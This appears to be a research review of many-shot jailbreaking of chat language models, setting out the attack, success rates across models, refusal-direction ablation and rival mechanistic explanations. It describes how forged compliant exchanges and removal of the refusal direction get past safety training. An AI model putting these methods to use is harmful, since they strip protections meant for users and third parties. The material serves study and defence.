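# Why many-shot and long-context jailbreaks work: diluted safety signals or in-context learning

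## Background: the attack and the rival explanations

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on chat language models. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an AI assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request. A model that refuses the request when it is sent alone will often fulfil it after enough of these examples. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested the attack on Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model. Five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently.

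Researchers disagree about why the extra examples help. Anil and colleagues think the model learns from them, much as it would learn any other task from examples. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the length of the prompt matters more than its content, and that even meaningless filler can weaken a model's refusals. A defence has to stop the learning if the examples teach the model to comply, but filtering out harmful examples will not help much if length is the cause.

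### The attack

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can use at once, counting the prompt, any earlier conversation and the reply so far. Anil and colleagues report that context windows grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens (a long essay) to as many as 10 million (several novels). The older windows were too small to hold hundreds of example exchanges.

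In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or behaviour from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, give the example of a prompt that lists English words with their French equivalents, after which the model translates the next English word into French. Each example in the prompt is called a shot, or demonstration.

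After the main training on large amounts of text, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good replies and then use reinforcement learning to reward better replies over worse ones. The model learns to decline harmful requests during these later stages. Labels in the training conversations mark who is speaking, usually the system, the user or the assistant. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that text under the assistant's label normally shows the model behaving as its developers want, because training optimises that text. A forged exchange puts examples of misconduct under the same label.

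In 2023 Rao and colleagues proposed placing a few such exchanges before a request, which they called "few-shot hacking", and Wei and colleagues studied the method as the "in-context attack". Anil and colleagues judged that standard safety training was enough to handle these short versions, but it failed against the long one.

Researchers measure the attack in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, as scored by a judge or classifier. It is stricter than a count of replies without a refusal, since a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing usable. The negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful reply. More likely replies score lower, so a reply with a probability of one half scores 0.69 and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. The score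 can fall a long way before the model ever produces the reply, and in Anil and colleagues' experiments it fell along a power law as the number of shots grew.

### How tokens influence one another

Current chat models are nearly all transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer in two steps, leaving out some details. Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$:

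$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_1^{(l)}, \dots, x_i^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Only attention carries information between positions, so the demonstrations can affect the reply only through attention. The vector at the last position of the prompt then determines the first token of the reply.

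Each layer contains several attention heads. A head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the position that is gathering information, and a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

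where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. This function is the softmax. The head's output is the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, which the layer transforms and adds to the residual stream.

The weights sum to one, so every added token takes share from the others. Suppose a harmful request is 20 tokens long, and each of its tokens has a score (the quantity inside the exponential) 4 points above that of every other token. The request gets about 52% of the head's attention when there are 1,000 other tokens, but only about 1% when there are 100,000. The head could restore the old share by raising the request's scores another 4.6 points, the natural logarithm of 100. Attention is therefore diluted if the scores stay fixed, but whether this happens in a trained model depends on how the scores change as the prompt grows.

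### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for the internal signal that makes a model refuse. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual-stream activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

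This gave one candidate vector for every layer and every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. The refusal direction is the candidate that best controlled refusal on a further 32 instructions of each kind while changing the model's other behaviour least.

A difference of averages could be a by-product of refusal rather than a cause, so the researchers tested what happened when they removed or added the direction. To remove it, they subtracted each activation's component along it, $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, at every layer and position, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then complied with many of them. To add the direction, they set $x' = x + r$ at a single layer, and the models began to refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B, a small Google model, refused to list the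 benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The effect appeared in all 13 open chat models tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but the method also works on later ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Removing the direction raised the attack success rate from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless instructions from 94% to 1%. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses a close variant of the method on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, contrasting prompts the model refused with prompts it did not.

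Zhao, Fu and colleagues track the refusal signal with a single number, the refusal component $R = \langle h_{\text{last}}, \hat{r} \rangle$, which is the projection of the residual stream at the last input token onto the refusal direction.

Researchers are less sure what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues allowed that it might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that activations at the last token of the instruction group requests by whether they are harmful, while activations at the last token of the whole prompt group them by whether the model refuses. A jailbroken model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Jailbreaks differ in which signal they suppress. Of the three examined in *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one suppressed the refusal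 signal, one suppressed the harmfulness signal, and one suppressed both.

Readings of the harmfulness signal need particular care because they may largely reflect which token happens to end the instruction, as they did in 71 of 75 training runs in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026).

Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, including those based on safety and on the model's own limits. Steering along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour, so one direction is still a usable measure. But removing a direction left other refusal components in place,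 so a fall in one projection does not prove that the whole mechanism has failed.

### Superposition and interference

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is some property of the input that the network stores as a direction in activation space. At most $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in $n$ dimensions, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks that fitted five features into two dimensions once each feature was rare enough in the data. Features stored this way interfere with each other. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $f_i$ of length one, a readout along $f_i$ gives $a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \langle f_i, f_j \rangle$, where the sum is the interference from all other active features. When few features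 are active, the sum stays small and the network can filter it out with a threshold. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that this filter works only while the total interference stays bounded. Carefully chosen small disturbances can push it past the bound, and in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition formed. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, says it is unresolved how much of large networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

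### The rival explanations

In this debate, "dilution" can refer to any of three claims about different quantities, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Attention dilution is the claim that a harmful request receives a smaller share of attention as other tokens are added to the prompt. In symbols, $\sum_{j \in H} \alpha_{ij}$ falls, where $H$ is the set of tokens in the request and $i$ is a position where the model is forming its reply. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, suggest something like this for benign padding, which lengthens the prompt without adding harmful demonstrations. Padding on the same topic as the request weakened refusals much more than unrelated padding did. They guess that the model largely ignores unrelated text, so that text takes little attention away from the request. If so, the number of added tokens is a poor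 measure of dilution.

Refusal dilution is a fall in the refusal component $R$ as the context grows. Zhao, Fu and colleagues introduced the term for the effect of long stretches of harmless reasoning. On their account, harmful tokens raise the component and harmless ones lower it, until it drops below the level at which the model refuses. They trace the fall to attention, but $R$ can also fall for reasons unrelated to length. Arditi and colleagues showed this on Qwen 1.8B with an adversarial suffix, a string optimised to defeat refusal. The suffix reduced the refusal signal to roughly the level of harmless requests and shifted the attention of the most important heads away from the instruction. Random suffixes of the same length left the signal high. Attributing a low $R$ after a long prompt to the prompt's length therefore requires a control of equal length.

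In the interference explanation, the request may keep its attention and activate the refusal feature at full strength, but a long and varied context also activates many other features whose small overlaps with the refusal direction add up. If the overlaps have random signs, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of active features and can raise $R$ as easily as lower it. Refusals would then be expected to become erratic before they became rare. If most overlaps point against refusal, the sum grows in proportion to the number of active features and produces the same outward behavior as refusal dilution. The toy models show that interference occurs in small networks with synthetic inputs, so applying the idea to long prompts is an extrapolation.

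In the in-context learning explanation, the demonstrations show an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model adopts that behaviour for the rest of the conversation. This doesn't require a weakened safety signal. The effect depends on the content and number of the demonstrations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, liken the process to temporary fine-tuning on the harmful examples. Others describe it in terms of updated beliefs or a task vector, an activation pattern that carries the demonstrated task.

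In-context learning is hard to separate from refusal dilution as an explanation, because a model that has learned to comply should also show a lower refusal component, so a fall in $R$ during a many-shot attack fits both. Benign padding separates them better, but it has to be plain prose, because harmless questions with helpful answers also demonstrate an assistant that answers whatever it receives. Kim and colleagues suspect that models learn a general habit of answering from such examples.

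The positional-shift explanation is that safety training rarely or never covers some token positions and distances, so the habit of refusing may not extend to them. Shah and colleagues propose a version based on distance, in which a request separated from the reply by a long text is unfamiliar because refusals in typical safety data immediately follow the request. This version cannot explain ordinary many-shot jailbreaking, where the request comes last, next to the reply. A version based on absolute position can, because the request and the reply both come after tens of thousands of tokens. When a harmful request comes at the end of a long harmless text, the model should still refuse if distance is the problem, but be more likely to comply if absolute position is.

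Several of these mechanisms may operate together, and their mix may differ between models. Each prediction below is for one mechanism alone, with dilution treated as an effect of context length. For the comparison at fixed length, Kim and colleagues varied the number of shots by filling the same number of tokens with roughly 128, 512 or 2,048 demonstrations.

| Explanation | (a) Harmless text of equal length replaces the harmful shots | (b) Shots increase at fixed length | (c) The request moves within the prompt | (d) The attack is short |
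|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention dilution | The attack keeps its strength if the text draws as much attention | No change | No change from the token count alone; refusal weakens if scores fall with distance | Little or no effect |
| Refusal dilution | The refusal component falls as far, and the attack keeps its strength | No change | Refusal follows the component at the last token; no fixed direction | The component stays high, with little effect |
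| Feature interference | The attack keeps its strength if the text activates as many features; repetitive text does less | Little change, unless the extra shots add variety | No clear prediction | Little effect |
| In-context learning | The attack loses most of its strength | Success rises with the number of shots | The attack weakens if the request no longer follows the demonstrations; position in harmless text is irrelevant | A few shots already make compliance likelier, perhaps too little to change the success rate |
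| Positional shift | The attack keeps its strength | No change | Large change: success rises with distance from the reply, or with later absolute position | No effect at lengths that safety training covered |

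## How attack success grows with the number of demonstrations

Anil and colleagues' measurements of the attack are still the most complete. They tested it on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. These models are from 2023, so the figures are out of date, but most later work builds on them. Llama 2 accepted only 4,096 tokens, so it could be tested with fewer demonstrations. The study left out Google's models because they did not expose the token probabilities required for the measurements.

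The tests covered three kinds of task. In the malicious-use tests, the final request broke the usage policies of large AI companies, such as by asking for help with a deception. The personality tests asked yes-or-no questions, and the harmful answer was the one that a psychopath, narcissist or similar character would give. The insult tests used 568 ordinary questions, such as one from someone who wants a new guitar. Each came after demonstrations in which the assistant answered such questions with abuse.

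Claude 2.0 gave these percentages of harmful replies in the malicious-use tests:

| Demonstrations | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods | Violent or hateful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 5.86 | 1.95 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 18.36 | 8.20 | 11.72 | 3.91 |
| 64 | 36.72 | 33.20 | 31.25 | 13.67 |
| 128 | 51.17 | 64.45 | 39.84 | 28.91 |
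| 205 | 72.66 | 67.58 | 57.42 | 39.06 |

On the deception requests, the attack success rate rose from 0.39% with one demonstration to 5.86% with 16, 36.72% with 64 and 72.66% with 205. The rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. Claude 2.0 was most resistant to violent and hateful requests, and even after 205 demonstrations it gave no harmful reply to about 60% of them.

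The other tasks needed fewer demonstrations. About eight were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user more than half the time, and 256 pushed the rate above 90%. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the harmful answer nearly every time when the prompt contained more than about 128 demonstrations.

Some members of the team repeated the malicious-use experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model had a 2% success rate.

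### Why the researchers also measured likelihood

The top rows of the table are hard to interpret. Every entry is a multiple of 1/256, so 0.39% is one reply in 256. The classifier that sorted the replies agreed with human labels about 98% of the time, so a few successes at one or eight demonstrations could be classification errors. The first demonstrations may have no effect, or one too small to detect.

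Negative log-likelihood gets around this. The researchers averaged it over many requests and sets of demonstrations, where $a^*$ is a harmful reply to the final request $q^*$ and $(q_i, a_i)$ are the $n$ demonstrations before it:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P\left(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \dots, q_n, a_n, q^*\right)\right]$$

Suppose the harmful reply is a single word and the demonstrations lower its score from 16 to 8. Its probability rises about 3,000-fold, from about one in nine million to one in three thousand, but a test with 256 requests would probably produce no successes at either score. If the score falls again to 4, the probability is 1.8%, and the test should produce a handful of successes.

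The measure has a weakness when replies are long. The score of a reply is the sum of the scores of its tokens:

$$-\log P(a^* \mid c) = -\log P(a^*_1 \mid c) - \sum_{t \ge 2} \log P\left(a^*_t \mid c, a^*_{<t}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the whole prompt. A model's first few words usually show whether it will refuse. The remaining terms measure how well the model predicts the rest of a reply that has begun to comply. Demonstrations improve this prediction too, because they show the usual length, layout and tone. In the malicious-use tests the scores ran into the hundreds, so most of the sum probably came from these later tokens, and some of the decline may have little to do with safety. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the personality tests, where the answer is only "yes" or "no", and their scores followed the same kind of curve.

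### The power law

For all three kinds of task, Anil and colleagues fitted the scores with

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast added demonstrations lower the score. $K$ is the floor, the score that would remain after infinitely many demonstrations. $C$ sets the height at which the curve starts. If $K$ is zero, taking logarithms gives $\log \mathrm{NLL} = \log C - \alpha \log n$, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes with slope $-\alpha$ and intercept $\log C$. If $K$ is positive, the line levels off.

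The researchers treat the intercept as a measure of how likely the harmful reply is with no demonstrations. This reading is loose, because the formula has no finite value at $n = 0$. The fitted score at one demonstration is $C + K$.

Take made-up values of $C = 16$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, and a one-word reply:

| Demonstrations | Score | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.00001% |
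| 4 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 2 | 14% |
| 256 | 1 | 37% |

In this example, each fourfold increase in demonstrations halves the score, from the first demonstration to the last. This smooth process produces probabilities that stay near zero up to 16 demonstrations and then climb steeply, so someone who looked only at the probabilities might wrongly suspect that a safeguard had suddenly failed.

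Now suppose that safety training doubles $C$ to 32 and leaves $\alpha$ alone. The number of demonstrations needed to reach a score $L$ is

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

To bring the score down to 1, the attacker previously needed $16^2 = 256$ demonstrations and now needs $32^2 = 1{,}024$, so doubling $C$ has quadrupled the length of the attack. The multiplier depends heavily on the exponent $\alpha$. Doubling $C$ multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 16 if $\alpha$ is 0.25 and by 1,024 if it is 0.1.

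A higher intercept can therefore be a decent defence for a model with a limited context window, as the researchers acknowledge. But when $K$ is zero, some finite number of demonstrations will still work. To rule that out, the exponent must be zero or the floor must be above the score the attacker needs. The researchers therefore judged fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by which parameters each one changed.

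The simple formula fits badly when there are few demonstrations. The models' curves became straight on logarithmic axes only after enough shots. For this reason Anil and colleagues also tried a bounded power law:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

The extra parameter $n_c$ marks roughly where the curve starts to bend downwards. The score hardly changes when $n$ is well below $n_c$, and the formula behaves like an ordinary power law when $n$ is well above it. At $n = 0$ the formula gives a finite value, $C + K$. It fit the psychopathy results well for a set of Anthropic models older than Claude 2.0, even with few demonstrations, though the researchers acknowledged that the extra parameter might explain the good fit.

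Other curves fit about as well as a power law. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared four curves on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tasks included harmless reasoning questions and many-shot attacks built from HarmBench. The average normalised error was 0.168 for the power law, 0.164 for a bounded power law, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.163 for a curve derived from Bayes' rule. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

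The formulas differed more clearly when used to extrapolate. In tests on small models trained on synthetic data, Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian curve had the lowest error at 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the simple power law and 0.114 for the bounded law. The power law describes the measured range adequately, but its forecasts at ten times that range deserve much less trust.

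### Results on later models

Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power-law pattern in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, using prompts of up to 8,192 tokens. With four demonstrations, judge models marked at most 7% of its replies to harmful questions as inappropriate. With the longest prompts, which held 28 to 48 demonstrations, they marked 21% to 46%, depending on the question set. In an insult test like the earlier one, the figure reached 96% or 97%.

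Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reproduced the personality results on the same Llama model and also tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The probability of the harmful answer rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, usually changing fastest near 50%. Most of the change happened within 128 demonstrations.

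The newest evidence comes from *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which studies attacks on models that accept images as well as text. The attack success rate increased with the number of harmful demonstrations on every model tested, including GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.5 and four sizes of Qwen3-VL. Because these results are success rates, they confirm the direction of the trend on recent models but give little information about the exact curve.

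Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that fine-tuning its models on safe replies that follow unsafe demonstrations effectively neutralised even 256-shot attacks, with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests. This is hard to reconcile with the success of far shorter attacks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model in the same family.

Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. Meta's benchmark ended with a request unrelated to the earlier messages, and Anil and colleagues found that such a mismatch usually weakens the attack. The insult and personality tests also target behaviour that training on refusals might not cover. But neither difference explains the results for ordinary harmful questions in Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, so Meta's fix was probably narrower than its description suggests.

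### What moves the intercept and what moves the exponent

In the insult tests, Anil and colleagues changed the speaker labels in the demonstrations by swapping the user's and assistant's labels, translating both into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". The intercept shifted considerably, but the slope stayed about the same. The shift appeared to favour the attacker, possibly because safety training had used only the standard labels.

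Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result on Llama 3.1 8B. When they replaced the standard labels with invented ones, the slopes became flatter, and the judges found almost no inappropriate replies to harmful questions at the greatest lengths tested. The researchers suspect that the model was too small to understand the new labels. If they are right, the attack depends on the model recognising the demonstrations as a conversation in which an assistant complies, and harmful text of the same length would not be enough on its own.

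Adding a second jailbreak can also help the attacker when the prompt is short. Anil and colleagues combined the demonstrations with a jailbreak that pushes the model to begin its answer agreeably, and harmful replies became more common at every prompt length they tried. They count this as lowering the intercept. An optimised suffix had a less regular effect, which was very large for a request sent alone and much smaller after many demonstrations.

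Within the Claude 2.0 family, the exponent varied with model size, and larger models had steeper curves and needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given likelihood of a harmful reply. In a summary on Anthropic's website, Anil and colleagues argued that in-context learning would explain this result well, because larger models are often better at learning from examples in general.

The pattern does not hold for every task. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a different formula fitted an older family of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In that formula, larger models have a lower floor $K$ but the same exponent. This formula did not fit the psychopathy results. Because the link between model size and the speed of in-context learning varies with the task, it offers only modest support for the explanation.

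Ordinary safety training raised the intercept. Anil and colleagues measured the curves at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As training went on, the harmful reply became less likely at the start, but the exponent did not fall. (One figure caption in the paper calls this a decrease in the intercept. The main text calls it an increase, which matches the formula above.)

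Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model concentrates probability on its most likely replies, and that alone might raise the score of an unusual reply. The researchers tested this by rescaling the output probabilities with softmax temperatures between 0.7 and 1.9. The best setting, 1.3, undid only a small part of the rise seen during training.

A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning supports the same conclusion. Arora and colleagues found that tuning made harmful behaviour less likely at the outset but did not stop it from emerging after many demonstrations.

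Anil and colleagues then trained models to resist the attack. They fine-tuned a model to give harmless replies after up to 10 demonstrations, whether or not the demonstrations were harmful, and tested it with up to 30. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude 2.0 model, they included attacks with up to 10 demonstrations in reinforcement learning, where the reward model penalised harmful replies. Both methods raised the intercept and left the exponent on harmful demonstrations largely unchanged.

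They also measured how harmless demonstrations affected harmless replies. After enough fine-tuning, the slope for these replies went to zero, because the model already gave such replies and had nothing left to learn from the demonstrations.

The result counts against a simple version of the positional-shift explanation. If safety training had only failed to cover prompts this long, training with up to 10 demonstrations should have flattened the curve over at least that range, but the results from 1 to 30 demonstrations still fit a curve with roughly the same exponent as before.

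There are two reasons for caution. First, the team showed trends on many datasets without error bars, so a small change in slope could have gone unnoticed. Second, the likelihood score covers the whole reply. Training might have made the model much less willing to start complying, while the demonstrations kept improving its predictions of the rest of the reply. The slope could then stay steep even if attacks rarely succeeded. The summary by Anil and colleagues gives some evidence against this second possibility, since it reports that the fine-tuned model did eventually produce harmful replies when the prompt contained enough demonstrations.

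Ackerman and Panickssery reached the opposite conclusion about the exponent. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of harmless conversations and attacks that ended in a suitable reply. After fine-tuning, the slope on one set of harmful questions was still slightly negative, at −0.011, so extra demonstrations still helped the attack a little. On two other sets and on the insults, the slope was between 0.001 and 0.010, and extra demonstrations no longer helped. The judges approved of at least 96% of the fine-tuned model's replies to the longest attacks that used standard labels.

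Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to their training data, half of whose attacks used invented speaker labels. Without those examples, they report, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Their training attacks contained up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults, and their tests stopped at 48 demonstrations, whereas Anil and colleagues tested at three times the length they trained on. The flat slopes on Llama therefore show that training can stop the attack at the lengths it covers, but the model's behaviour at several hundred demonstrations can only be projected. For the one set of questions where the slope stayed negative, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 demonstrations.

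The fine-tuned model was still as good at a harmless task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt, labelling ones and zeros as odd or even. Anil and colleagues had worried that protecting a model from the attack might damage in-context learning in general, if the attack and in-context learning rely on the same internal circuits. At these lengths, at least, the model could learn to ignore the attack's examples and still use harmless ones.

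### The comparison with harmless tasks

If the attack is a form of in-context learning, harmless tasks should improve with more examples in a similar way. Anil and colleagues tested this on six sets of questions unrelated to jailbreaking, covering logic, trivia, common sense, pronouns, common misconceptions and claims about well-known things. On each set, the negative log-likelihood of the target answer fell along a power law as the number of examples grew. They took this as some evidence that the attack and in-context learning on harmless tasks share a mechanism, and in their summary they wrote that many-shot jailbreaking can be seen as a special case of in-context learning.

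The comparison is imperfect because the harmless tests used the base model from which Anthropic trained Claude 2.0, before any safety training, whereas the attacks targeted finished chat models. The two sets of results also share only the type of curve. A shared exponent would be a much closer match, but the exponents varied between tasks.

The insult tests are better evidence for in-context learning, although the researchers do not present them that way. A question about buying a guitar contains no danger for a long prompt to hide and gives the model no reason to refuse, so a weaker refusal signal would not change its polite answer. The model has to get the idea of insulting the user from the demonstrations. These scores also follow a power law, so at least one version of the attack shows the typical curve with no obvious role for dilution. Dilution could still contribute when a request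 is harmful and the model would otherwise refuse it.

We can't tell from the curve alone how much of the growth comes from the demonstrations and how much from the length of the prompt, because in all these experiments prompts with more demonstrations were also longer. Anil and colleagues cite 2023 work by Xiong and others in which a model's prediction error on ordinary text, without demonstrations, also fell as a power law in the number of preceding tokens. Kim and colleagues could even jailbreak Llama models by filling the prompt with copies of a single harmless exchange, which leaves little new to learn after the first few copies. In a toy model, Anil and colleagues obtained a power law from two different mechanisms.

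## Why two different mechanisms produce the same curve

Anil and colleagues built their toy model to see whether power laws would appear in a system simple enough to analyse by hand. They found two sources of power laws. Extra demonstrations average out noise, and they draw attention away from a token that appears only once in the prompt. The second effect is a form of attention dilution, even though the toy model describes in-context learning.

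### The three stages

Take a prompt that pairs things with their colours (banana with yellow, grass with green) and ends with "sky" and an arrow. The toy model handles it in three stages:

1. The earlier layers gather the information from each demonstration at its last token, such as "yellow".
2. One attention head in a middle layer spreads its attention evenly over those last tokens and writes the result to a token in the final question, here the arrow.
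3. The remaining layers combine the head's output with the question and produce the answer. They receive nothing else from the demonstrations.

The head's output is a simplified task vector. An even simpler case is a model that continues a repeated sequence such as "a a a a". One head copies the identity of each token to the next position. A second, called an induction head, attends to earlier positions whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the tokens at those positions. The induction head serves the same function as the averaging head in stage 2.

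Let $v_i$ be the vector that the head would write if it attended only to demonstration $i$. With $n$ demonstrations it writes the average:

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

The rest of the model turns this average into a probability that the attack succeeds, $f(x + h_n)$, where $x$ stands for the final question. In this analysis, the attacker picks the demonstrations at random, so the $v_i$ are independent and share a mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.

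### A power law from averaging

Averaging $n$ independent vectors leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the covariance from $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma/n$. One demonstration therefore points the model in the right direction on average, and adding more only reduces the scatter.

To see how scatter affects success, write $\epsilon_n = h_n - \mu$ for the error in the average and expand $f$ around the point $x + \mu$:

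$$f(x + h_n) \approx f(x+\mu) + \nabla f \cdot \epsilon_n + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon_n^{\top} H\, \epsilon_n$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the slope of $f$ at that point and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term contains squared errors, which do not cancel, and their average size is $\Sigma/n$. The expected success rate is therefore

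$$\mathbb{E}[f(x+h_n)] \approx f(x+\mu) + \frac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The success rate approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. (The paper leaves out the factor of one half, which doesn't affect the exponent.)

For example, suppose that the model complies with probability $f(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 across demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grows, the success rate approaches 95.3%. By the formula, it is 8.2 percentage points below that limit with one demonstration, 2.0 below with four and 0.5 below with sixteen. Noise lowers the success rate here because the probability is close to its ceiling, so an unlucky demonstration reduces it more than a lucky one raises it.

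If the scatter is symmetric, averaging in this one-number example can't produce a success rate that starts below 50% and has a limit above 50%. But Claude 2.0 went from almost never complying with deception requests to complying with most of them. The rate could start that low with a more complicated $f$ that depends on many directions at once, though a simpler possibility is that the mean also moves. Chen and colleagues observed this in two open models, where the average activation for a harmful request drifted steadily as demonstrations increased from 1 to 16.

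### A power law from dilution

The second source does move the mean. Softmax never gives a token exactly zero attention, so the head must also attend a little to tokens other than the last one in each demonstration. Most of these other tokens increase in number with the demonstrations, and their combined share of attention stays about the same, but the start-of-sequence token, which opens every prompt, appears only once.

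Suppose this fixed token has an attention score $s$ points higher than each demonstration's. Its share of the attention is

$$a_n = \frac{e^{s}}{n + e^{s}}$$

and, leaving out the scatter, the head writes

$$h_n = a_n v_0 + (1 - a_n)\,\mu$$

where $v_0$ is the fixed token's contribution. With $s = 4$, $e^s$ is about 55, which gives these values:

| Demonstrations | Fixed token's share of attention | Local exponent |
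|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 64 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 1,024 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The local exponent is the steepness of the share's curve on logarithmic axes at that point. It approaches 1 only when the demonstrations far outnumber $e^s$. The formula $a_n = (1 + n/e^s)^{-1}$ is the bounded power law from the previous section, with an exponent of 1 and a bend at $n_c = e^s$.

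Expanding $f$ again gives

$$f(x + h_n) \approx f(x+\mu) + a_n\,\nabla f \cdot (v_0 - \mu)$$

This time the first-order term does not vanish, because the fixed token's effect is always in the same direction. For large $n$ the share is close to $e^s/n$, so the gap between the success rate and its limit again shrinks as $1/n$.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, derived the same two terms for one layer of simplified linear attention. The final query is their fixed item, and its weight with $n$ demonstrations is $1/(n+1)$. They also looked for both effects in trained models, mainly DeepSeek-Coder-7B, using harmless tasks such as naming the next letter of the alphabet. The scatter of the task representations shrank at roughly $1/n$, and so did the distance between their average and its estimated limit. Averaging and dilution can therefore occur together in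 a trained model, at least on simple tasks.

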